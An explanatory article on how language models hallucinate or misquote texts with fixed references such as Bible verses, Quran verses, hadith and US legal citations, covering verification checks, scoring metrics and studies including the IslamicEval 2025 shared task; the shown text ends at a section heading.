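# Hallucination and Faithful Quotation in Texts with Fixed References

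## How fixed references make quotations checkable

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Sometimes the result reads well but is false, which researchers call hallucination. Quotations are especially prone to this. A model may give a Bible verse in words that appear in no Bible, or cite a court decision that never existed. With most texts, a reader who doubts a quotation has to search for the passage. Scripture, court decisions, statutes and technical standards are easier to check because editors divided them into numbered units, and people who quote them usually give the number. This number is called a canonical reference, and by convention it identifies the same unit of the text regardless of page layout. A program can use it to look up the passage and compare the wording with the quotation.

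### The address systems

| Text | Parts of the address | Example | What stands there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | book, chapter, verse | John 3:16 | "For God so loved the world" |
| Quran | sura, ayah | 2:255 | the Throne Verse |
| Hadith | collection, number | Sahih al-Bukhari 1 | the report on deeds and intentions |
| US court decisions | volume, reporter, first page | 576 U.S. 644 | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, on same-sex marriage |
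| US federal statutes | title, section, subsection | 28 U.S.C. § 1334(b) | bankruptcy jurisdiction |
| Technical standards | standard, version, clause | ISO 9001:2015, 7.1 | resources for quality management |

The Bible's chapter and verse numbers were added long after its text was written. Stephen Langton, later Archbishop of Canterbury, introduced the chapters around 1200, and the French printer Robert Estienne added the verses in the mid-16th century. A sentence does not always end where its verse does. The sentence that begins at Ephesians 2:8 continues into 2:9, so a program that compares a quotation with one verse at a time will reject an accurate quotation of the whole sentence. The Quran is divided in much the same way, into chapters (suras) and verses (ayahs). Hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did, come in collections by different compilers. Publishers have numbered some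 collections in more than one way, and the same report can circulate in several wordings, so hadith need their own scoring rules.

American case citations were originally used to find opinions in printed volumes. A reporter is a series of volumes that prints court opinions, and the last number in a basic citation is the page where the opinion starts, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Citations* explains. Online copies still use that number although they have no pages. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) breaks down a fuller example, *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The case name is followed by the volume (997), the reporter (the Federal Reporter's second series), the opinion's first page (762), the pincite, which is the exact page the writer relies on (767), and the court and year. The volume, reporter and first page are enough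 to find the opinion, but the redundant parts help a checker because an error in one part will usually conflict with the others.

The United States Code arranges the general and permanent federal laws into 54 titles by subject, according to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features*. Titles also have chapters and parts, but a citation can leave them out because, as the U.S. Metric Association points out, section numbers do not repeat within a title.

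### Four checks, in order

The first check is whether the reference leads to anything. For American cases, the *Citation Lookup and Verification API* does this for free. It is run by the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind the case-law database CourtListener, and it searches about 18 million citations and returns a status for each one submitted. For 576 U.S. 644, it returns the case. For 1 U.S. 200, which has the correct form but matches no case in the database, it returns "not found". "33 Umbrella 422" looks like a citation but names no known reporter. 1 H. 150 is ambiguous because "H." can stand for Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, and two of those have a case at that volume and page. A person can do the same check by hand, and the Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* still recommend opening the printed volume to see which case is there.

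A failed lookup is weaker evidence of a fabricated citation in case law than in scripture. The Bible and the Quran have short, complete lists of valid references, so a failed lookup shows that the reference does not exist in the edition being checked. In case law, it shows only that one database lacks the citation, which may or may not be fabricated. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs of 2012 to 2021, and CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them, about a tenth. Most of the missing citations used the private numbering of Westlaw and Lexis, two commercial databases.

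If the address leads to a real text, the name cited with it must also match. Someone who cites 576 U.S. 644 as *Smith v. Jones* has given a real address but the wrong case name. This is a misattribution, which means that a real text or source is given the wrong address, name or author. Section headings in statutes can be used for the same check, but most Bible verses have no name or heading to compare.

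The next check compares the quoted words with the words at the cited place. If they differ, the quotation is a misquotation. A program can do this too, but it needs the full text and not just an index. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note that a database lookup exposes missing cases and mismatched names, but any further check requires the opinion itself. Checking a pincite also requires a copy with page breaks, since the quoted words may appear in the right opinion but on a different page.

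Last, the passage has to support the claim. A writer can cite a real case correctly, quote it word for word, and still misrepresent it by using it to support something the court never held. Looking up the citation won't reveal this. Someone has to read the passage and judge whether it supports the claim, and a language model that does this is also making a judgment. Experts mostly agree on such judgments. When a second expert reviewed 40 of the labels Liu and colleagues had given to errors of this type, the two sides agreed on 95% and found the rest borderline. The study's five kinds of citation error roughly follow the order of these checks.

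### Two errors that people made

The briefs in that collection predate ChatGPT, so their mistakes are human. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, access to CourtListener and the web and had it check excerpts. It found more than ten errors that the lawyers had missed.

A brief in *Abbey v. United States* cites *Vela v. City of Houston*, 216 F.3d 659 (5th Cir. 2001). Justia's *216 F.3d*, a contents list for volume 216, has no case beginning on page 659. *United States v. Andreas* begins on page 645 and the next case in OpenJurist's *Opinions from 216 F.3d* begins on page 680, so page 659 apparently falls in the middle of *Andreas*, a price-fixing appeal from a different circuit. The year does not fit the volume either, since Justia dates most of its cases to June and July 2000 and *Vela* was decided in December 2001.

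A program that stopped at this point would wrongly report a possible fabrication. A search by name finds the Fifth Circuit's *Vela v. City of Houston* (2001), on overtime pay for the city's paramedics, at 276 F.3d 659. Somebody had written the volume number as 216 instead of 276. If another case had happened to begin on page 659 of volume 216, the citation would have led to a real case, and only the name would have revealed the mistake. So when no case matches the volume and page, a good checker searches for the name and the quoted words before calling anything invented.

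Checking the address and the name would not catch the other slip. A brief in *Loveridge v. Hall* quotes "jurisdiction over all civil proceedings", but the correct wording is "jurisdiction of all civil proceedings". The source is probably 28 U.S.C. § 1334(b), *Bankruptcy cases and proceedings*, which gives federal district courts "original but not exclusive jurisdiction of all civil proceedings arising under title 11", the bankruptcy title. The subject also fits, since the Tenth Circuit's *Loveridge v. Hall* (2015) concerned whether a suit against a bankruptcy trustee belonged in a bankruptcy court.

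Only comparing the words reveals this error, because "over" keeps the meaning and is what most people would say today. The Department of Justice's *Jurisdiction Of The District Court* uses it to paraphrase subsection (a) as "jurisdiction over all bankruptcy 'cases'". That is fine in a paraphrase, which only has to keep the meaning, but a writer who adds quotation marks is also vouching for the exact words.

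### Why an address needs an edition

All of this assumes that people agree on which text a reference points to. That text often depends on the edition, meaning the particular translation, text tradition or dated version used to check the quotation.

The Psalms are the classic source of trouble for fixed references. Hebrew manuscripts and the Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation, divide them differently, so the Greek number is one lower for Psalms 11 to 113 in the Hebrew count. "The Lord is my shepherd" opens Psalm 23 in a Protestant Bible and Psalm 22 in an Orthodox one. Verse numbers also differ in 62 psalms, because some traditions count the heading as one or two verses and others do not. "Have mercy upon me, O God" is therefore 51:1 in the King James Version, 51:3 in a Hebrew Bible and 50:3 in the Septuagint. Psalm 151 appears in most copies of the Septuagint but has no counterpart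 in the standard Hebrew text. Finding the reference for a quotation can also produce two right answers, since Psalms 14 and 53 are nearly identical.

Translations word verses differently even when they number them the same way. Psalm 23:1 ends "I shall not want" in the King James Version and "I lack nothing" in the current New International Version. Both quotations are correct, but a checker with only one of these translations would count the other's wording as a misquotation.

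A statute's wording can change while its address stays the same. In January 2002, § 1334(b) opened with "Notwithstanding any Act of Congress". Congress amended it in 2005, and the U.S. Code (2015) has "Except as provided in subsection (e)(2), and notwithstanding any Act of Congress". A lawyer who quoted the old opening in 2002 was right, but a program that holds only today's text would mark the quotation wrong. The words "jurisdiction of all civil proceedings" are the same in both versions, so the *Loveridge* slip matches neither version. The Code also rearranges the laws that Congress passed. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel warns that it does not reproduce them verbatim and that section numbers usually differ, so one provision can have one address in the Code and another in the original act. A standard's address includes the year because the same clause number can cover different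 subjects in different versions. Clause 7.1 of ISO 9001 covered the planning of product realization in the 2008 version and covers resources in the 2015 version.

Court decisions have the opposite problem, because one text can have several addresses. *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the 2010 decision on campaign spending, is cited as both 558 U.S. 310 and 130 S. Ct. 876 because two reporters printed it. Lissner (2015), in *Our New Citation Finder*, uses this case to show how CourtListener sends such parallel citations to the same page. A table of equivalents solves the problem for whole cases, as it does for psalm numbers. It does not help with pincites, which point to a specific page, because each reporter has its own page breaks.

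### Normalization

A program usually normalizes two texts before comparing them, which means it removes differences that people have agreed to ignore. The Free Law Project (2024) spent months on more than 50 million citations to collect every reporter and its variant abbreviations, so its tool treats "576 US 644" as "576 U.S. 644" and finds the case.

Quotations also need to be normalized before they are compared. Suppose a model gives Psalm 23:1 as "The Lord is my shepherd: I shall not want" and the reference text is "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not want." A character-by-character comparison fails the quotation because of three capitals, a colon and a missing full stop. Converting both to lower case and removing the punctuation turns each into "the lord is my shepherd i shall not want", so the quotation passes, and few readers would disagree with that result.

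Under the same rule, "over all" still counts as a misquotation, as it should. But many search engines also discard short common words such as "of" and "over", and a checker that did the same would pass the *Loveridge* quotation. Stripping punctuation can also hide errors. Lawyers put square brackets around anything they have altered in a quotation, and Liu and colleagues list as an error a brief with "egregious or arbitrary" where "[egregious] or [arbitrary]" was correct. A program that removes brackets before comparing can't find that mistake. In Arabic, people often leave out the vowel marks when they type, so a checker that requires them will fail many good quotations. Yet changing a single vowel in Quran 9:3 changes the meaning from God and his messenger disowning the idolaters to God disowning both the idolaters and his messenger.

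Some differences are a matter of taste, such as "fact checking" against "factchecking". Liu and colleagues put these in an optional class, where a checker gets credit for flagging a difference but loses nothing for letting it through. Any score means little until the scoring rules are stated.

### How to read the scores

**Exact match** is the share of quotations that equal the reference text after the stated normalization. If a model recites ten verses and seven match, it scores 70%. A verse with one wrong word counts the same as a verse the model made up.

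**Word error rate** is more forgiving. Count the words that someone would have to substitute (S), delete (D) or insert (I) to turn one text into the other, and divide by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

"Jurisdiction over all civil proceedings" has one substitution in five words, so its word error rate is 1/5, or 20%. A 1631 edition of the Bible omitted "not" from a commandment and printed "Thou shalt commit adultery", which is one deletion in five words, also 20%. The measure counts every word error equally, however much it changes the meaning. Using the wrong edition as the reference also distorts the score. An exact quotation of Psalm 23:1 from the New International Version, scored against the King James Version, has two substitutions and a deletion in nine words, for an error rate of 33%.

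The next three scores describe a checker that flags suspicious citations. Take a filing with 40 citations, 10 of them false, and a checker that flags 12, of which 8 really are false. **Precision** is the share of flags that are right, 8/12 or 67%. **Recall** is the share of false citations that the checker caught, 8/10 or 80%. **F1** combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

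Here it comes to 73%. A checker that flagged all 40 would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 25% and its F1 only 40%. The scores also depend on what counts as a hit. Liu and colleagues count a flag if the flagged words contain the labelled error or lie inside it.

Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. The checker in the example wrongly flagged 4 of 30 good citations. At the same rates, if 10 of 1,000 citations were false, it would catch 8 and wrongly flag 132, so its precision would fall to about 6%. Test sets often contain far more errors than ordinary documents. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of their brief excerpts and warn that this does not reflect the real rate.

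**Abstention** means a model gives no citation or answer because its confidence is too low. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 65 right, while another answers only 60 and gets 54 right. The first gives more correct answers, but the second is right 90% of the time when it answers, and it gives 6 false citations instead of 35. The second model's figures are not much use without the share of questions answered, since a model could reach 100% accuracy by answering a single easy question.

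To abstain sensibly, a model needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, and **expected calibration error** measures how far the two differ. Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. For example, suppose a model gives 60 citations at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right (75%), and 40 at 50% confidence, of which 18 are right (45%). The gaps are 15 and 5 points, and the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. Lower is better, but a model can have a low error even when its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to discard. This model got 63 of 100 citations right, so stating 63% confidence every time would have given it a calibration error of zero without indicating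 which 37 were wrong.

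## Reciting Bible verses from memory

The Bible should be the easiest text for a model to quote closed-book, meaning from what it learned in training, with no search or supplied text, because websites, sermons and novels quote its verses so often. But those quotations come from dozens of English translations, so a model may mix their wording when someone asks for a verse in one translation.

### Eleven models, six prompts

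In December 2024 Ben Kaiser gave six Bible tasks to eleven models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024), a summary of Kaiser's post, reports that the models ran at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks the most probable next word. Five tasks asked for text from either the New International Version (NIV) or the King James Version (KJV), and one asked for a reference. A single wrong word counted as a failure.

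| Task | Translation | Models that passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| John 3:16 | NIV | 10 |
| Obadiah 1:16 | NIV | 3 |
| The verse after 2 Chronicles 11:13, which the prompt quoted | KJV | 7 |
| Lamentations 3:19–24 | KJV | 8 |
| The whole of Romans 6 | KJV | 10 |
| The reference for a verse about the earth being filled with knowledge of God's glory | none named | 11 |

Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all six. Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's small version of the 405B model, passed two. It has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 405 billion. All eleven models are now about two years old, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

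### How the models got Obadiah wrong

Eight models failed to reproduce Obadiah 16, a verse few people know from the shortest book of the Old Testament. In the NIV, it begins "Just as you drank on my holy hill" and then prophesies that all the nations will drink in their turn.

Six of the eight came close. Llama 3.1 70B's only error was "you have drunk" for "you drank", a word error rate of 7%. GPT-4o mini began "For as you have drunk" and later wrote "drink and swallow" where the NIV has "drink and drink". Both phrases appear in the English Standard Version, another modern translation. Gemini 1.5 Flash also changed the NIV's "hill" to "mountain", the word used in the English Standard and King James versions. These models had evidently learned the verse but mixed up its translations. Llama 3.3 70B did this even with John 3:16, the best-known verse in the Bible, writing "one and only begotten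 Son", which combines the NIV's "one and only Son" with the KJV's "only begotten Son".

Llama 3.1 8B invented its verse: "The people of the city of Tahpanhes will be destroyed and laid waste." Tahpanhes was a town in Egypt that Jeremiah mentions. Obadiah never mentions it, since his prophecy is against Edom. Still, the sentence sounds like biblical prophecy, and its verse reference exists.

Llama 3.3 70B made a different kind of error, a misattribution. It gave verse 15 instead of the requested verse, with only one extra word at the start.

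One answer can contain more than one of these errors. Asked for Lamentations 3:19–24, Llama 3.1 8B started at the first verse of the chapter, departed from the text and then inserted Job 7:5, "My flesh is clothed with worms and clods of dust", word for word. The same model recited all of Romans 6 with nine word errors in about 485 words (2%), which is still a failure under exact match.

### What six prompts cannot show

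Obadiah was clearly the hardest task, but the test cannot show why. The verse is obscure, and the prompt asked for it in the NIV, which is under copyright, whereas the KJV is in the public domain in most of the world. The verse from 2 Chronicles is hardly better known, and seven models got it right in the KJV, but that prompt also quoted the preceding verse, which gave the models text to continue from. Separating these causes would require asking for the same verses in several translations with the same prompt.

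The three perfect scores are also weak evidence of a low error rate. A model that misquotes 15% of the time would still get all five quotations right 44% of the time (0.85⁵). The five passages contain 32 verses, but these are weaker evidence than 32 independent tests, because 23 of them come from one famous chapter, and a model that knows some of the chapter probably knows the rest. If the verses were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be below 1% (0.85³²). Only two of the 32 are from the NIV.

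### YouVersion's 15% and 60%

Bobby Gruenewald, the founder and CEO of YouVersion, gave much worse figures in March 2026. YouVersion reports more than a billion downloads of its Bible apps. The Christian Post's *AI's Bible misquotes range from 15% to 60%, YouVersion CEO says* quotes him as saying that the best model, with the most popular translations, "misquotes Scripture at least 15% of the time". He put the figure as high as 60% for some models. He said this inaccuracy is why YouVersion has not launched a chatbot that answers theological questions.

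Neither that report nor Premier Christian News' *YouVersion CEO warns AI misquotes scripture up to 60% of the time* specifies the models, the number of verses, the prompts or the scoring rule. YouVersion does not appear to have published a method, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. That may change, since YouVersion is now working with developers and AI companies on benchmarks for the accuracy of Bible quotations, according to the German article *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026). Gruenewald raised the problem again in November, in Christianity Today's *YouVersion's Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026).

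Three models from 2024 made no mistakes in Kaiser's test, yet the best model of early 2026 supposedly got at least one verse in seven wrong. A stricter scoring rule could account for much of this gap. Gruenewald said that in Bible translation "every word and punctuation is meaningful", and The Christian Post notes that some of the errors may involve commas or minor changes of wording. In Kaiser's test, all 17 failed answers contain at least one wrong word, so no model failed over a comma alone. If punctuation had counted, a model that recited 2 Chronicles 11:14 perfectly would have failed, because Kaiser's reference text lacks the colon that ends the verse in the KJV.

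Suppose a model recites 100 verses. It gets 85 exactly right, changes only punctuation or capitals in 11, and changes words in 4. Its error rate is 15% if every difference counts, but 4% if only changes to words count. In *How to set up your LLM as a Bible study tutor*, Larry Sanger, the co-founder of Wikipedia, calls Bible quotations from language models "stunningly accurate". The worst slips he has caught were wrong punctuation at the end of a verse and, once, a missing clause. This is one user's impression, but it is consistent with a model that would score badly if every comma counted.

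The correct wording of a verse also depends on the translation, which a prompt may not name. Even a named translation can have more than one wording, because translations are revised. The NIV of 1984 had "I shall not be in want" in Psalm 23:1, and the 2011 revision changed this to "I lack nothing". Many older web pages quote the 1984 wording as the NIV, so a model may have learned both under the same name.

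Marking a whole verse wrong for any error also makes small error rates look large. If wrong words fell at random, one in about 150 would spoil 15% of 25-word verses, and one in 28 would spoil 60%. This is only a rough guide, because real errors cluster in verses the model has memorized poorly. The 15% figure can't be interpreted without the scoring rule, since it could reflect misplaced commas or invented verses.

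Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, tested 46 models and found that they score very highly on multiple-choice questions about the Bible, above humans. But picking the right answer from a list is easier than reproducing a verse. No public test seems to have measured word-for-word recall in the models of 2025 and 2026, let alone compared it across translations, languages, or famous and obscure verses. *Benchmarking Generative AI on Quranic Knowledge* sorts 200 verses into four levels of familiarity by their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Its questions are also multiple-choice, but the same sorting would work for comparing how well models recite famous and obscure Bible verses.

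### Why a model can recite a text at all

During training, a model predicts the next word of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct word more likely. Every copy of John 3:16 moves the parameters in the same direction, and after enough copies the model gives the verse such a high probability that it can write the verse out. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) call this memorization in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The usual test is to give a model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the original words. Kaiser's 2 Chronicles prompt worked in much the same way.

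The probability that a model recites a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(passage) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A small chance of error at each word adds up over a whole verse. Obadiah 1:16 has 28 words in the NIV. If a model gives each correct word a probability of 99%, it will recite the verse correctly about 75% of the time. At 95% per word, this falls to 24%.

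Those figures assume that the model picks words at random according to their probabilities. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely next word, which can make its quotations less accurate. Cooper and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby*, using Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model. Given the start of a passage, the model had a 14.3% chance of continuing with Fitzgerald's exact words. Always picking the most likely next word produced a slightly different version with an overall probability of 14.8%. The model would therefore misquote the passage every time at temperature 0, but would get it right about one time in seven if it picked words according to their probabilities.

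Something similar may have happened with "have drunk" in Obadiah. A model that fails at temperature 0 may still have learned the correct wording, and one that passes may still get words wrong in an ordinary chat, where there is usually some randomness.

Counting only exact copies also misses much of what a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on passages from Wikipedia and counted a passage as memorized if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of reproducing it. By that standard, it had memorized 1.42% of the passages exactly and 2.57% when they allowed a few small differences. In some experiments, a model had no measurable chance of reproducing a passage exactly but more than an 85% chance of getting it nearly right. A model that had memorized a Bible verse this way would almost always misquote it, but only by a word or two.

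Unlike most Wikipedia text, Bible verses appear in the training data in many nearly identical versions. After "as you", the NIV continues with "drank" and the English Standard Version with "have drunk". Including "NIV" in the prompt should make "drank" more likely, but the model may still produce "have drunk" if that wording is more common in the training data. This would explain why the near-misses tend to contain wording from other translations.

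### Other languages

YouVersion says it offers Bible texts in more than 2,400 languages, and most of these texts must have far fewer copies online than the English versions. Training on a text in one language may help a model with the same text in another, but probably not with its exact wording.

*OWL* (2025) separates these kinds of memory using novels. It compares English texts with their official translations and with translations that the models had not seen. In separate tasks, models name a passage's book and author, fill in a missing character's name, and continue the passage. Continuing the passage is closest to reciting a verse, but the score measures overlap with the original, so a partly correct continuation gets partial credit. The errors resemble those that models make with verses. OLMo 2 13B attributed a passage from *Dune* to *Altered Carbon*, another science fiction novel,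 and Llama 3.1 405B put "Mildred" where the text had "Hermione".

A model could use the plot to recognize a scene in a translation it has never seen, but it could hardly recite that translation. The same should be true of scripture. A model that knows what John 3:16 means can express it in Swahili, but it can quote a particular Swahili Bible only if it has learned that Bible's wording. Even Gruenewald's 15% was for the "most indexed" translations.

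### Echoes without an address

Recognizing a verse in another writer's prose also takes memory of its wording. Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, used language models to look for biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's novels. Models are trained on a great deal of literary criticism, so they might have been repeating what scholars had already written about McCarthy. To test this, Cameron gave 13 short passages to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without naming McCarthy or the King James Bible.

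Another model had written four of the passages minutes earlier, imitating McCarthy's style and planting an echo of the KJV in each, so no critic could have discussed them. All three models found all four echoes. GPT-5 also noticed that in one passage the numbered hairs of Matthew 10:30 belonged to the sparrows instead of to people. Three more passages imitated McCarthy but contained no biblical echo, and the only false alarm on these was a tentative suggestion from GPT-5.

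Google's filter against reciting existing text blocked Gemini's first answer to the passage that echoed Isaiah 40:6, on grass and the flower of the field. When Cameron asked for a paraphrase, Gemini named the right verses. So a missing quotation does not always mean that the model can't reproduce the words.

The models had the most trouble with a passage from *The Road*, in which "the clocks stopped at 1:17". Critics have long connected this time with Revelation 1:17, in which John falls down as if dead before a vision of Christ. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention the verse, and Gemini named it only as a possibility. Cameron concludes that models do not readily recognize a number as a citation, and that they were not simply repeating the critics. The evidence is limited, with 13 passages and one run per model. The clue also leaves out the book, and Genesis, Matthew and Romans each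 have a 1:17 too. Kaiser's models all found the right reference from a description of the verse's content, but a clock time has no wording for a model to match.

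## Quotations from the Quran and hadith

The Quran has few competing texts compared with the Bible. Muslims recite it in Arabic and regard the exact wording as God's own, and printed copies agree on nearly every word, though their spelling and vowel marks vary. Models that answer religious questions in Arabic often quote both the Quran and hadith. *IslamicEval 2025*, by Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025), describes a competition for programs that catch errors in such quotations. To run it, they first had to measure how often models make these errors.

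### Six models and 251 questions

The organizers took 251 Arabic questions from an earlier competition on the Quran and put them to six models, asking for evidence from the Quran and hadith. This gave 1,506 responses, including five cases where one model failed to answer. Three linguists from Egypt with expertise in Islamic studies then marked every passage a model had presented as a verse or hadith and labelled it correct or incorrect. For each error, they copied out the complete text the model had apparently meant, or wrote "Wrong" if they could find none.

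A single error made a quotation incorrect. A wrong vowel mark counted as an error, but a missing one did not. An incomplete verse or hadith also counted as an error, even if every quoted word was right. This rule is strict for long verses. A model that accurately quoted only the first sentence of Quran 2:282, a verse on recording debts that fills about a page in many printed copies, would have failed. The annotators ignored chapter and verse numbers, so a perfect quotation with the wrong number counted as correct. The results therefore measure misquotation and invention but not misattribution.

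| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84.06% | 654 | 59.33% |
| Gemma-2-9b, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.01% | 467 | 63.17% |
| Gemma-2-9b, fine-tuned | 548 | 65.33% | 372 | 38.17% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 41.72% | 83 | 26.51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.86% | 55 | 1.82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 4.77% | 564 | 0.53% |

All six models are small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the table is weak evidence about the best models of December 2026. Size does not explain the differences among these six. ALLaM, a Saudi model built for Arabic, is the smallest and quoted verses most accurately. Engineers in Qatar had fine-tuned the two Gemma models, or trained them further for their own purposes. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, general-purpose models from Alibaba and Meta, got almost everything wrong.

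Llama's failure was also hard to notice from its answers. It produced 564 hadiths, more than any model except ALLaM, but only three were correct. Qwen3 also reproduced hardly any hadiths correctly, but it produced only 55.

### More accurate quotations, but more wrong verses

The two Gemma models allow a comparison of answers with and without retrieval grounding, which means fetching passages from a trusted collection and giving them to the model with the question. With retrieval, the share of correct verses rose from 65% to 82%, and the share of correct hadiths from 38% to 63%.

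But the model with retrieval also wrote much longer answers, averaging 742 words instead of 153, and quoted three times as many verses. It therefore produced more wrong verses in total, about 294 compared with 190, or 1.2 per answer compared with 0.8. Wrong hadiths fell from about 230 to 172. Someone choosing between the two systems would want to know both the percentage of quotations that are wrong, which matters to a reader who checks each one, and the number of wrong quotations per answer, since a reader who trusts the whole answer is exposed to all of them.

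With retrieval, 18% of the quoted verses and 37% of the quoted hadiths were still wrong. The search may have fetched the wrong passages, or the model may have altered passages while copying them or added others from memory. Some of the quotations counted as errors may be accurate but incomplete.

### Finding the quotations and judging them

The competing teams had to build programs that find each quotation in an answer, judge whether it is correct, and supply the correct text if it is not. The organizers scored these subtasks separately, each on 104 answers, and compared the results with baselines that require no knowledge of the Quran or hadith.

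| Subtask | What the baseline does | Baseline | BurhanAI | HUMAIN | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the quotation (F1) | Marks nothing as a quotation | 36.17% | 90.06% | 87.20% | 86.11% |
| Judge it (accuracy) | Calls every quotation correct | 70.00% | 88.60% | 86.14% | 89.82% |
| Correct it (accuracy) | Calls every error uncorrectable | 67.52% | 66.56% | 68.18% | did not enter |

In the first subtask, every character in an answer belongs to a verse, a hadith or neither. The organizers averaged the F1 scores for these three classes, so a program that cut off the last word of a verse lost only a little of its score.

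BurhanAI won with o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. As Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues explain in *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task* (2025), language models are bad at counting characters, so the team let o4-mini write and run short programs to calculate where each quotation began and ended. Another routine searched the 64 characters on each side of the quotation for words that indicate a verse or a hadith. The team also tried several versions of GPT-5, but none made its top three results. A GPT-4.1 mini model fine-tuned on 460 examples reached 87.10% and was faster and cheaper.

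To find misquotations, a team from the Saudi AI company HUMAIN asked GPT-4o to rewrite each answer with brackets around the quotations. Because a model may change a word or a space when it rewrites a text, the team then aligned each rewritten answer with the original to recover the quotations' exact positions (Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues, 2025, *HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1*).

The reference text used the Uthmani script, the Quran's traditional spelling, which differs from modern Arabic spelling in many words, so a program could not reliably judge a verse by checking for an exact match. HUMAIN therefore accepted a verse if it was at least 90% similar to the reference. The team measured similarity with the longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. This method raised accuracy on verses from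 88% to 91% on the development set, which teams used to tune their programs.

The same tolerance lets real errors through. If a model replaces one five-letter word in a 100-letter verse, the similarity is still about 95%, so the misquotation passes. HUMAIN also removed all vowel marks before comparing, so it could not catch wrong vowels, which the annotators counted as errors.

TCE, a team with members at Tanta University in Egypt, had the best judging score. In *TCE at IslamicEval 2025*, ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues (2025) combined a search with a language model. For a verse, the search found passages that shared many words with the quotation in a similar order. For a hadith, it compared short strings of characters. GPT-4o then checked the candidates one by one and stopped at the first match. Its instructions required word-for-word agreement for verses but allowed small differences for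 hadiths.

On the development set, GPT-4o accepted 98.6% of the correct quotations, but 13% of the quotations it accepted were wrong. When the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma replaced it, 30% of the accepted quotations were wrong. So the main weakness of these checkers was accepting text that only resembled scripture. Without vowel marks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% to 87%.

The judging baseline shows that 70% of the quotations in the final test were correct, so a program that approved everything would have been wrong about 30% of them. TCE scored 89.82%, avoiding about two-thirds of those mistakes. But the table of six models implies that only about 53% of all the quotations were correct, so errors were less common in the final test than in the models' ordinary answers. Every program had to judge every quotation. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin later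 used the competition's data to build a method that can decline to judge.

### Why the best correction score barely beat giving up

HUMAIN had the winning correction score, 68.18%, and a program that called every error uncorrectable would have scored 67.52%. The published percentages fit a test of 308 wrong quotations, in which case HUMAIN got 210 right, the program would have got 208, and BurhanAI got about 205.

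The baseline scores so well because the annotators had written "Wrong" next to about two-thirds of the errors. They could find no verse or hadith that these quotations might have come from, because the quotations were either invented or too distorted to recognize. In the Bible test, by contrast, six of the eight failed attempts at Obadiah were close to the real verse.

HUMAIN's program first searched for an exact match after removing vowel marks and punctuation. If there was none, it looked for the most similar text by longest common subsequence, with a minimum similarity of 85% for verses and 75% for hadiths. A reranker, a model that scores how close two passages are in meaning, then compared the best candidates. If nothing was close enough, the program marked the error as uncorrectable. The subsequence method alone scored 57.48%, adding exact matches raised this to 65.91%, and adding the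 reranker raised it to 68.18%.

BurhanAI also went from strict to loose comparisons. It looked for exact matches first, then for similar spellings and meanings, and stopped as soon as it had a confident match. GPT-4.1 mini helped with the final decision. The team also tried giving GPT-5 the Quran and hadith collections as text files and letting it search them with its own programs, but this scored 61.04%, well below the baseline.

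The total score counts restored quotations and rejected inventions together. A program could match HUMAIN's score of 210 by restoring 60 of the 100 correctable quotations and rejecting 150 of the 208 inventions, or by restoring only two quotations and rejecting all 208 inventions. The first program would be much more useful as an editor, but it would also attach a genuine verse to an invention up to 58 times. The organizers did not publish the two counts separately, so it is impossible to tell how many quotations HUMAIN restored.

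Omayrah and colleagues found two kinds of errors especially difficult. In one, the model's text covers the same story as a real verse in different words, so comparing the wording misses the connection. In the other, an invented verse shares a word or two with real verses, and the program has to disregard the overlap. Mubarak and colleagues conclude that it would be better to prevent the errors by giving models authentic text while they write. The Gemma results support this only in part, since many quotations were still wrong with retrieval.

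### Why hadith is harder

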